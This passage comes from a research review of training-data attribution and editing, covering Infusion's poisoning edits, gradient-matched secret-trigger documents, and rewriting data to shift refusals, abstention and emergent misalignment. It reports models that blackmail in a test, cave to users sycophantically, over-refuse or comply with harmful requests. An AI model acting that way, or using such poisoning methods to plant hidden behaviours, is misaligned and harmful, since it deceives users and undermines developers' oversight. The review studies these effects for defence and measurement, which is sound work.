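where ℓ_z is a network's loss on z and L is its average loss. Extra weight on z favours the networks that do well on z, so if those networks also have a high φ, the average μ rises. Take three equally weighted networks with φ equal to 1, 2 and 3, whose losses on z differ from their average losses by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.2, so χ_z is 0.2, and more weight on z raises μ.

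Wang and Murfet estimate the covariance by continuing training with added random noise and recording the losses along the way. This requires no retraining and no inverse Hessian. If the loss is a quadratic bowl and both φ and ℓ_z are linear in the parameters, the covariance reduces to the influence-function formula, again up to a constant.

Collecting the susceptibilities gives the matrix χ in dμ = χ dh, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. To see where the inverse solution, dh = χ⁺dμ, puts its effort, one can split χ into pairs, each linking a pattern of data weights v_k to a combination of observables u_k with strength σ_k:

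$$dh=\sum_k\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\langle u_k,\,d\mu\rangle\,v_k$$

Because of the factor 1/σ_k, a structure only weakly linked to the data needs a large shift in weights. Linear predictions are least reliable for large shifts.

#### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the".

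The second-strongest pattern in χ linked this circuit to repeated sequences in the data, so the method had to reweight the tokens in those sequences to change the circuit. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with intermediate values for weaker links, and trained four models with each setting.

A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and become stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

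All these changes went in the predicted direction. But it is not surprising that a model trained without a loss on repeated sequences fails to learn repetition, and a simple rule that searched for repeated word pairs might have picked much the same tokens. Estimating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

#### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment is a better test because the right data are less obvious. Small transformers learned to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. Wang and Murfet used training data that left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules then fit all the data. The Nested rule checks the order of the brackets, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows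 which rule it has learned, because a Nested network rejects them and scores near 1, while an Equal-Count network accepts them and scores near 0.

The observable here is the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low. In Bayesian theory, when two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ is more probable. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that ordinary training also favours the solution with the smaller λ. To favour Nested, they aim to lower its λ and raise that of Equal-Count.

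Suppose that each unit of extra weight on three training examples changes λ for Nested by 2, 0 and 1 respectively, and λ for Equal-Count by 0, 2 and 1. The smallest change in weights that lowers λ for Nested by 1 and raises λ for Equal-Count by 1 is dh = (−½, ½, 0). The third example's weight does not change because it affects both rules equally. For these targets, the smallest solution is proportional to the difference between the two rows of χ whenever the rows have equal length.

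Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences and looked for the largest gaps between networks that had learned different rules. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences were correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, and putting extra weight on them was predicted to favour Equal-Count. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two. If each opening bracket is a step up and each closing bracket a step down, these sequences also spent more steps below zero than above it. Extra weight on them was predicted to favour Nested.

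They then wrote rules to generate more sequences of each type and built two new datasets from the original 200,000 examples. For the first, they removed 36,600 random incorrect sequences and added two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested ones. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
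|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

Both datasets shifted the final behaviour as intended. The effect was strong with the almost-nested data, where every network learned Equal-Count. When Wang and Murfet measured λ in 15 of the original networks, they found that the almost-nested data had raised it for Nested and barely changed it for Equal-Count, as predicted. The almost-equal data was meant to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell in all the networks, most of all in the Nested ones. Because this still favoured Nested relative to Equal-Count, the behaviour shifted in the intended direction, though not for the intended reason.

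Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear approximation, which is plausible because they had replaced two-thirds of the incorrect sequences. But it also means that achieving the intended behaviour is weak evidence that the predicted mechanism produced it, and a larger network might not have such a convenient second way to reach that behaviour.

Patterning, as tested here, reweights or removes existing examples and adds new ones. Unlike Infusion, it does not calculate edits to an example's content. Wang and Murfet edited text in two side experiments, shortening runs of spaces and lengthening runs of closing curly brackets, but they chose those edits by hand.

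### Protecting everything else

An objective that measures only the wanted behaviour does not penalise changes to the model's other behaviour. In the earlier example of the line y = θx, moving the third point one unit to the left raises the prediction at x = 5 from 3.93 to 5, but it also raises the prediction at x = 1 from 0.79 to 1. Because the model has only one parameter, any edit that changes one of these predictions also changes the other.

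A network has far more freedom, but Infusion's optimisation does not use it to protect other behaviour. Its only constraint is the size limit ε. The method relies on tiny edits to the data having a large effect on f, and those edits can also have a large effect on other behaviour. Sometimes the effect stays narrow. When Liu and colleagues applied PIL to a single class, birds, the network failed on birds but classified the other pictures about as well as before. But in the induction experiment, suppressing the circuit also altered the model's responses to numbers and parts of words, and raised its loss on ordinary text.

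An explicit protection would name some other behaviours g₁, …, g_m and penalise predicted changes in them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\Delta f(\delta)-\kappa\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\Delta g_j(\delta)\big)^2$$

The constant κ sets how much of the gain in f the editor will give up. The editor can compute each Δg_j with the same influence formula as Δf, which requires one more vector (G + λI)⁻¹∇θg_j per protected behaviour.

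A more general penalty would measure how far the model's outputs have moved on a broad sample of inputs. Subtracting this penalty from f would not change Infusion's edits, because Infusion computes ∇θf only at the original parameters, where the penalty is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore zero. To affect the edits, the penalty has to apply to the predicted movement of the parameters, using second derivatives.

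Infusion includes no such term. The closest test is in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which reweighted the training examples of a 9-billion-parameter reward model instead of editing them. Developers use reward models to score responses when training chatbots, and these models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias using pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the incorrect one does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

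The observables were the losses on the three sets of pairs. The target was better performance on Hard and worse on Easy, since part of the Easy score comes from the bias. After retraining, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but the model did much worse on safety prompts that it should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. They then split the target into 15 parts, one for each difficulty level within each of five kinds of prompt.

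| Change in accuracy, percentage points | 3-part target | 15-part target |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench Normal | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | −1.4 | −4.3 |

The finer target, which listed more behaviours, improved the overall RM-Bench score but reduced the gain on Hard. The loss tripled on RewardBench 2, which was not part of either target.

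## What happens when the training data is text?

An edited image goes into the training set exactly as the calculation produced it. For a text document, the same calculation changes its token embeddings, and anyone who wants to publish the result has to turn those embeddings back into words.

### The distance to another word

Suppose an edit moves the embedding of token a from e_a to e_a + δ. The simplest way back to text is to pick the token with the nearest embedding. This gives a different token b only if b is nearer than a, which requires

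$$\delta\cdot(e_b-e_a)>\tfrac12\,\|e_b-e_a\|^2$$

The edit therefore has to cover more than half the distance from a to b, measured along the line between them. If "bee" is at (0, 0) and "cat" is at (1, 0), an edit of (0.6, 0) turns "bee" into "cat", but an edit of (0.4, 0) rounds back to "bee". So does (0, 5), which is much longer but perpendicular to that line. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the direction that raises f need not point towards any token.

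The size of the jump is also a problem for the influence formula, which assumes small edits.

Ma and colleagues used nearest-token rounding in one version of their method for making reasoning text bad training data. They estimated how changes to the text's embeddings would affect a stand-in student model after one training step, kept the changes within a small limit, and rounded the results to the nearest tokens. Students trained on the resulting text did worse, so some of the edits must have survived the rounding. Asking a language model to rewrite the text hurt the students' performance considerably more, and Ma and colleagues leave open why.

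### Training on embeddings that are not words

Someone who controls the training code can train on embeddings without rounding them to tokens. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the embeddings of ordinary web text so that a training step on them would lower a model's loss on reference data. They then fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on the adjusted embeddings.

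The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 94.5% on a set of maths word problems before fine-tuning, 96.6% after fine-tuning on 200 passages of real text, and 97.2% after fine-tuning on the adjusted embeddings of the same passages. It is odd that general web text improves maths scores. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated six of them three times, the adjusted embeddings had the highest average in four of the six. Fine-tuning on random embeddings with the same mean and spread made the models worse.

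So embeddings that match no text can be useful training data, at least as inputs. The models still learned to predict the original words. When Zhang and colleagues converted one adjusted maths problem to tokens for inspection, they got fragments of words in several scripts. They did not train on the converted version.

In *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how rounding embeddings to real tokens affects training. They generated short film reviews whose gradient matched that of real ones, alternating between adjusting the embeddings and rounding them. Before fine-tuning, their model classified 69.6% of reviews correctly. Fine-tuning on the generated reviews raised this to 80.8% when they rounded to the nearest token, which produced strings of unrelated words, and to 90.0% when they rounded to the nearest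 of the 200 tokens most likely to come next, which produced readable reviews.

The unrestricted choice is by definition closer to the calculated embedding, yet it produced text that was worse for training. Closeness in embedding space is evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from a text. The two sets of reviews also differed slightly in size (57 and 68), which may explain a small part of the gap.

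### A probability for every word

Infusion's experiment on ordinary text uses a different technique, which Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, developed for optimising prompts. Each position in the document holds a probability p_v for every token v in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings, Σ p_v e_v. At the start, each position gives its original token a probability of 1. Each round then has four parts:

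1. Move the probabilities along the slope of the objective.
2. Return to the nearest valid set of probabilities. If the step produced the numbers s_v, this is p_v = max(s_v − ψ, 0), with ψ chosen so that the total is 1.
3. If the probabilities are too spread out, as measured by 1 − Σp_v², concentrate them.
4. Read off the likeliest token at each position.

Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "bee", "cat" and "fly", a position starts as "dog", and the gradient step gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.05, −0.1). Subtracting ψ = 0.1 and replacing negative values with zero gives (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), which has a spread of 0.32. If the limit on the spread is 0.18, the third part moves the probabilities to (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The most likely token is still "dog", so the text stays the same unless "bee" overtakes "dog" in later rounds.

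This procedure always ends with real tokens, but it calculates slopes for mixtures of tokens that no document can contain. Geisler and colleagues reduce the error by concentrating the probabilities on fewer tokens. They also test the real text after every round and keep the best version. Testing a prompt this way takes one run of the model.

For a training document, a true test would require retraining. An editor could still get an estimate from the version of the influence formula that allows edits of any size. With z′ as the finished text,

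$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{n}\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\,v\big\rangle$$

Rosser and colleagues describe converting the edited documents to text only once, after 30 rounds. Computing one extra gradient per document after the conversion would reveal which edits had lost their value.

### Editing ciphers

The experiment with letter-shifting ciphers avoids the conversion. The model has about 4.8 million parameters and learns, for example, to turn "abba" into "bccb" when the prompt states a shift of 1. It was trained on 30,000 such examples, with ten passes through the set. The edits were meant to make the model use one shift when the prompt stated another.

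For each run, Rosser and colleagues selected 100 examples and repeated the last pass of training, as they had for images. For text, however, they calculated changes to the examples' embeddings and added these changes inside the model during training. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this. They give the edited share as 0.03% of the training data, but 100 out of 30,000 examples is 0.33%.

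The experiment covered every combination of stated and target shift for alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, a total of 676 + 841 = 1,517 runs. The two shifts were the same in 55 runs, so the target was a wrong answer in the other 1,462. The edits generally changed the model's probabilities but not its answers, as in the run described earlier.

This model is a hard target because its task is unambiguous and it was trained on more than 1,000 correct examples of each shift, assuming the shifts were spread evenly through the training data.

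### Why some shifts might be easier to reach

Rosser and colleagues found that some wrong shifts gained more than others, and suggest that the reason lies in how transformers learn this kind of arithmetic. Earlier research found that they often represent numbers as positions on circles, where adding a shift means rotating. A model may use several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. For a letter x, a stated shift s and an alphabet of N letters, its score for a candidate answer z is then roughly

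$$\sum_k a_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(x+s-z)}{N}\Big)$$

where a_k is the weight of frequency k. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. An answer that uses a shift d places away from the right one falls short by

$$\text{gap}(d)=\sum_k a_k\Big[1-\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kd}{N}\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model with N = 26 uses frequencies 1 and 13 with equal weights of 1. For d = 1 the gap is 2.03, but for d = 2 it is only 0.11. The circle with frequency 13 has just two positions, one for odd numbers and one for even, so two shifts that differ by an even number share a position. An edit then has a much smaller gap to overcome. With 29 letters, no frequency puts two different shifts at the same position, because 29 is prime.

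The results partly fit this account. With 26 letters, the edits worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number than when their difference shared no factor with 26. They worked less well overall with 29 letters. But Rosser and colleagues also report that the stated shift itself mattered, and that 11, 17 and 21 were harder to override. The gap depends only on the difference between the shifts, so it doesn't explain why a stated shift of 11 is harder to override than one of 10. Sharing no factor with 26 doesn't set these three shifts apart either, because nine others also share none.

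The evidence for circles is indirect too, since it comes from the model's losses, which depend mainly on the difference between the two shifts. A stronger test would be to find which frequencies the network used and then predict which shifts would be vulnerable. Two alphabets are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about prime and composite numbers.

### What the two correlations mean

Rosser and colleagues then compared the model's original loss on each target answer with the change in that loss after the edits. The correlation was 0.359 for 26 letters and 0.650 for 29, so the loss tended to fall further where it was already low, meaning the model already gave the wrong answer a higher probability. They conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies existing behaviour.

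The pattern is real but modest, since the original loss accounts for about 13% of the variation in the first case and 42% in the second (the squared correlations). The stronger correlation also belongs to the alphabet on which the edits worked less well, which fits poorly with the idea that amplification makes them work. The runs are also far from independent. If the losses depend mainly on the difference between the shifts, the 650 runs with a wrong target on the 26-letter alphabet contain only about 25 distinct situations.

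A more basic problem is that the model had learned to use all the shifts when asked, so no run tested whether the method could teach it a new skill. The correlations cover only easier and harder ways of misdirecting a skill it already had. A more direct test would be to train a model without one of the shifts and then target that shift.

### Editing stories

For ordinary text, Rosser and colleagues trained a model with about 8 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple children's stories, making about nine passes through it. The contrastive objective rewarded the model for preferring one animal word, such as "cat", wherever another, such as "bee", was correct.

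Infusion edited 100 stories for each pair of words, using the method with a probability for every token, and then repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The edits changed about 19 tokens per story, or roughly 10%. Those 1,000 steps cover 64,000 stories, or 3% of the collection, so the edited stories made up 0.16% of the retraining data. The model had already made almost nine full passes through the unedited collection.

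They paired each of ten correct words with each of ten target words, and 90 of the 100 pairs combined different animals. f rose by an average of 42.3 over those 90 pairs, with a spread of 39.9. This number is hard to interpret because f is a sum over every position where the correct word appears. If there were 1,000 such positions, a rise of 42.3 would mean that the probability of "cat" relative to "bee" grew by about 4% at a typical position.

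The target animal's probability rose more than that of the eight other animals, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00017). The effect was small, at 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for the corresponding measure on images. On average, the target became more probable than the correct word at only 0.1% of positions.

### An edit in the wrong direction

Rosser and colleagues print part of one edited story from a run meant to make the model produce "cat" instead of "bee". The edit removed "cat", inserted "bee" and "hive", and left the text garbled. Training on the result ought to make "bee" more likely, the opposite of the aim. The researchers present the example as a sign that the edits can be interpretable but do not comment on this mismatch. Nobody seems to have explained it since.

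A simple sign error is unlikely, because f rose in most runs. The explanation may lie in the two ways a language model uses each word in training, as a word to predict and as context for predicting later words. Suppose the calculation changes only the context and keeps the original words as the answers. Inserting "bee" and "hive" shortly before a place where the answer is "cat" then teaches the model to write "cat" in stories about bees, which is what the objective rewards. But once the edit becomes ordinary text, the model also learns to predict the inserted "bee" and no longer learns to predict any "cat" that the edit removed, so part of the edit works against the aim.

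This is a conjecture, because the published description does not make clear whether the answers changed along with the context during the calculation. Applying the influence formula to the finished text would test the conjecture. The example may also be unusual, since it is only one of the 10,000 edited stories that the 100 runs produced.

### Is amplification the best explanation?

Rosser and colleagues describe Infusion as most effective at amplifying what a model has already learned. They also list other reasons for the weak results on text, including less accurate influence estimates, a smaller relative budget and the conversion to tokens. Comparing their three experiments helps to distinguish between these explanations.

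| | Images | Ciphers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of retraining data edited | 0.22% | 0.33% | 0.16% |
| Conversion to tokens | No | No | Yes |
| What f covers | One photograph | Prompts with one stated shift | Passages with one animal word |
| Wrong answers achieved | About 30% of runs | Rare | 0.1% of positions |

Conversion to tokens can't be the whole problem, because the cipher edits were weak even without it. The share of edited examples doesn't explain the cipher results either, since it was higher than for images. The share may matter more for the stories, where the edits changed about 1,900 of the roughly 12 million tokens in the retraining data, whereas an image edit can change every pixel.

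The image edits had to change the label of a single photograph, and the classifier could still label other cars correctly. The text edits had to change which word the model predicted across many passages, while the rest of the training data reinforced the correct word in similar ones. This difference, shown in the third row of the table, would make the text task harder even with perfect influence estimates and no rounding.

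It is unclear how much the influence estimates contribute. Comparing the predicted and measured rise in f for each run would show whether the predictions were inaccurate or whether they accurately predicted small effects. If they were accurate, a better approximation of the curvature would not help much.

The best evidence that calculated text can do more than amplify comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different method, meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a language model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and answer, both made of random tokens, and adds documents that teach a model to connect the two without containing the full sequence. Nothing in the model's other training data would lead it to give that answer.

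To write these documents, Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient matching, as *Witches' Brew* did for images, with the secret sequence as the example to match. Each position again holds a probability for every token, and random noise keeps the mixtures close to single tokens. The final text is sampled from those probabilities. The researchers then trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, starting from different random weights from those the model used in the calculation had started with.

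In one test, the added documents made up 0.003% of the training data, or about 150,000 tokens out of 5 billion. There were four secrets, each with an answer of one token. A model that had not trained on the documents would list a given random token among its 20 likeliest continuations with probability 20/49,136, so it would do so for all four answers with probability

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4\approx 3\times10^{-14}$$

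The p-values for the trained model were as low as 10⁻¹⁴, so it must have listed essentially all the answers. For the largest model, with four answers of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as for models trained without the documents.

Ranking among the model's 20 most likely tokens is a weaker result than ranking first. The sample document that Bouaziz and colleagues print does not contain the whole secret prompt, but it does reuse pieces of it, including the pair "Hop Walter". Simple co-occurrence does not explain the effect, because documents that paired each prompt token with an answer token, surrounded by random tokens, achieved a p-value of only 10⁻⁴.

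These experiments contradict a strong version of the amplification hypothesis, in which calculated text can only bring out what a model already tends to do. They are weaker evidence about Infusion itself, because Bouaziz and colleagues wrote whole documents with no limit on their content, and the results are garbled enough for a simple quality filter to catch. Their target was also easier in that no other document trains a model to continue a string of random tokens, so little in the training data works against the secret answer. Infusion's edits had to outweigh thousands of stories in which "bee" was the right word.

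## Does rewriting examples work better than small edits or removal?

A developer who wants to change a language model's behaviour can delete a training example, count it twice, or replace its answer. Many experiments test the choice of examples and the choice of change together, so if the model's behaviour stays the same, the method may have picked the wrong examples or changed the right ones in the wrong way.

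The influence formula suggests that rewriting should have more effect than deletion. Let I(z) be an example's influence score, which is positive if extra weight on z would raise f. The predicted changes in f are then

$$\text{delete: } -\frac{I(z)}{n}\qquad \text{double: } +\frac{I(z)}{n}\qquad \text{replace } z \text{ with } z'\text{: } \frac{I(z')-I(z)}{n}$$

Suppose an example scores −2 and a better answer to the same question would score +6. In units of 1/n, deleting the example gains 2 and rewriting it gains 8. If the original scored +2, deleting it would lose 2, but rewriting it would still gain 4. Rewriting does better in both cases because it adds the new answer's effect as well as removing the original's.

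### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues tested this on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For f, they used the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples (2.5% of the data), the 1,600 lowest-scoring, and random sets of the same size.

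They then deleted a set, doubled its weight or rewrote its answers as stock replies, and retrained four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To encourage abstention, they used 80 ways of saying that the model could not answer, and to discourage it, 20 ways of agreeing to help.

Deleting or doubling examples had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights worked no better. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after rewriting to encourage abstention.

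| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top-scoring rewritten | Bottom-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The choice of which examples to rewrite clearly mattered. Rewriting random examples added at most 6 percentage points, while rewriting the better of the two selected sets added 14 to 21. The bottom-scoring set worked best in three of the models, as the formula predicts if the new answers all score about the same.

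On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with other ways of choosing examples, such as highest loss or largest gradients. Influence scores had the strongest effect by the end of training, while most of the alternatives had effects much closer to that of random selection. Ranking examples by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, also worked well. This suggests that the scores mainly identify questions relevant to abstention, and that the original answer matters less once a new one replaces it.

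The effect also grew with the number of rewritten examples, from 800 to 3,200, while deletion and doubling showed no such pattern.

However, the models became more willing to abstain without becoming better at judging when they should. When OLMo 2 7B trained on the rewritten bottom-scoring set, the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, while its accuracy over answerable and unanswerable questions combined barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The models did not start refusing every question, since the gains were largest on the two kinds of question that f covered, and on questions with missing context the selected examples often had less effect than random ones.

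### The same test on safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with the refusal of harmful requests as the target. The encouraging replies were 100 ways of refusing on safety grounds. Higher is better for every score they report.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench | WildGuard | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
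| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.644 | 0.516 |
| Refusals, top-scoring | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.764 | 0.252 |
| Refusals, bottom-scoring | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.947 | 0.732 | 0.368 |
| Refusals, random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.684 | 0.504 |
| Agreement, top-scoring | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| Agreement, bottom-scoring | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.657 | 0.348 | 0.420 |
| Agreement, random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.308 | 0.444 |
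| Deletion, top-scoring | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.696 | 0.472 |
| Doubling, top-scoring | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.604 | 0.536 |

Deletion and doubling again had little effect, but stock agreements lowered scores a lot. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, putting agreements in the top-scoring examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334. Putting them in random examples lowered it to 0.346, so selection added almost nothing on that test. Selection mattered more on two other tests of harmful requests, HarmBench (0.416 with top-scoring examples, 0.631 with random ones) and WildGuard (0.514 and 0.677).

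Selection was also necessary for strengthening refusals. Refusals in the top-scoring examples raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.880, while refusals in random ones left it at 0.795, almost the same as the baseline. Training on 1,600 responses that agree to anything may weaken a model's caution whatever the questions are, whereas refusing a harmless question about cooking may teach it little about dangerous requests.

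XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The model's score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 after refusal training, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign of substantial over-refusal. That is plausible, but the score fell to the same 0.252 when they trained the model to agree, which should make needless refusals rarer. XSTest also includes unsafe prompts for contrast, so a combined score could fall because a model refuses too much or too little, and the published figures do not separate these two causes.

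The scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are also odd, because they rose with refusal training and fell with agreement training. If they actually count refusals, their rise from 0.644 to 0.764 is better evidence of over-refusal than the XSTest results.

### Correcting answers instead of deleting them

Stock replies are a crude form of rewriting because they ignore the question. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested proper corrections on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chat examples, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. Without any intervention, it did so 28.5% of the time.

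Epifano selected some of the bad answers at random. In one version Epifano deleted them, and in the other a language model replaced each with accurate advice of similar length and tone. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Share of the bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

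The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but those at 25% and 50% are statistically clearer. Deletion has so little effect partly because it leaves so much bad advice behind. After half the bad answers were removed, the rest still made up a third of the dataset. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that about 5% of a bad-advice dataset, even when chosen at random, could make a model as misaligned as the full dataset could.

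Two controls help explain what the corrections do. Paraphrasing 10% of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice left the rate at 29.6%, so new wording alone does not seem to help. Replacing 25% with correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. Epifano infers that part of the benefit comes from good medical advice on any question, and the rest from fixing the answers to the questions that had bad ones. A second set of three runs gave a similar pattern, though the gap between adding answers to new questions and correcting the original answers was not statistically clear.

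The experiment also allows a rough comparison between the effect of choosing which bad answers to target and the effect of choosing what to do with them. Correcting a random 25% of the bad answers instead of deleting them lowered the rate by 7.3 points. Correcting the 25% that a judge model rated most harmful, instead of a random 25%, lowered it by a further 3.5 points.

Other researchers have found the same advantage in very different models. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), the company's interpretability team fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026 and tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. When the team substituted other models' answers for 734 prompts about dates, the date confusion largely disappeared. Replacing the answers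 to 540 role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. Removing those prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

Preference data are even simpler to rewrite. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two labels reverses this effect without any new text. The company Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, a model that had started to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the 30,000 most suspicious of 378,000 pairs cut this behaviour by 63%, while swapping their labels cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. According to Epifano, swapping did better than removal only at 30,000 pairs, the largest of the three sizes that Goodfire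 tried.

### Behaviours that removal cannot reach

Removal worked fairly well in Goodfire's case, but it often fails. J Rosser, the first author of *Infusion*, and Dohun Lee worked with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda on a broader test, which they published in July 2026 as *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its real fine-tuning data, using LoRA. They chose seven behaviours that became more common during fine-tuning:

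- bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- liberal-leaning answers
- answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a language-model judge and a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations). They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and tested it on 100 questions. Only refusal clearly fell more than it did when they removed examples at random. The model used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often as before, even without 10% of its training data. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" along with a word such as "feeling"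 or "concern".

They also stripped the bold markers from the training data and retrained, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. Stripping the markers is an unusually thorough form of rewriting, so rewriting does not always succeed where removal fails.

The bold result is not settled, however. One reader attempted a quick replication using Claude and found that removing bold markers from the right examples did help. In the replication, the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader suggested that the two sets of questions might differ.

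Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning elicits many of these behaviours instead of teaching them. OLMo 3's mid-training, the stage before fine-tuning, already includes reasoning and instruction-following data. The model may learn there how an AI assistant writes, including the bold text and balanced opinions, so that almost any fine-tuning data brings out all of these behaviours together. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Adding back the examples that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal restored it. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, though they tested only two behaviours on this version.

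This explanation fits the evidence, but the fine-tuned model was a poor substitute for a finished assistant. Only 49% of its answers passed a test for usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published model. Some of the measured behaviour may therefore reflect how consistently the model acted as an assistant.

Fine-tuning can also produce a behaviour that doesn't depend on any small part of the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 of the about 260,000 preference pairs had little effect.

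In half of the pairs, the preferred responses came from a large model that caved in to users 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that caved in 35% of the time, and reversing all their labels lowered this to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues reversed the labels to locate the cause, but reversal would be a poor fix because it teaches the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

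### Can influence scores find the examples that matter?

To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment.

| How they chose examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
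|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
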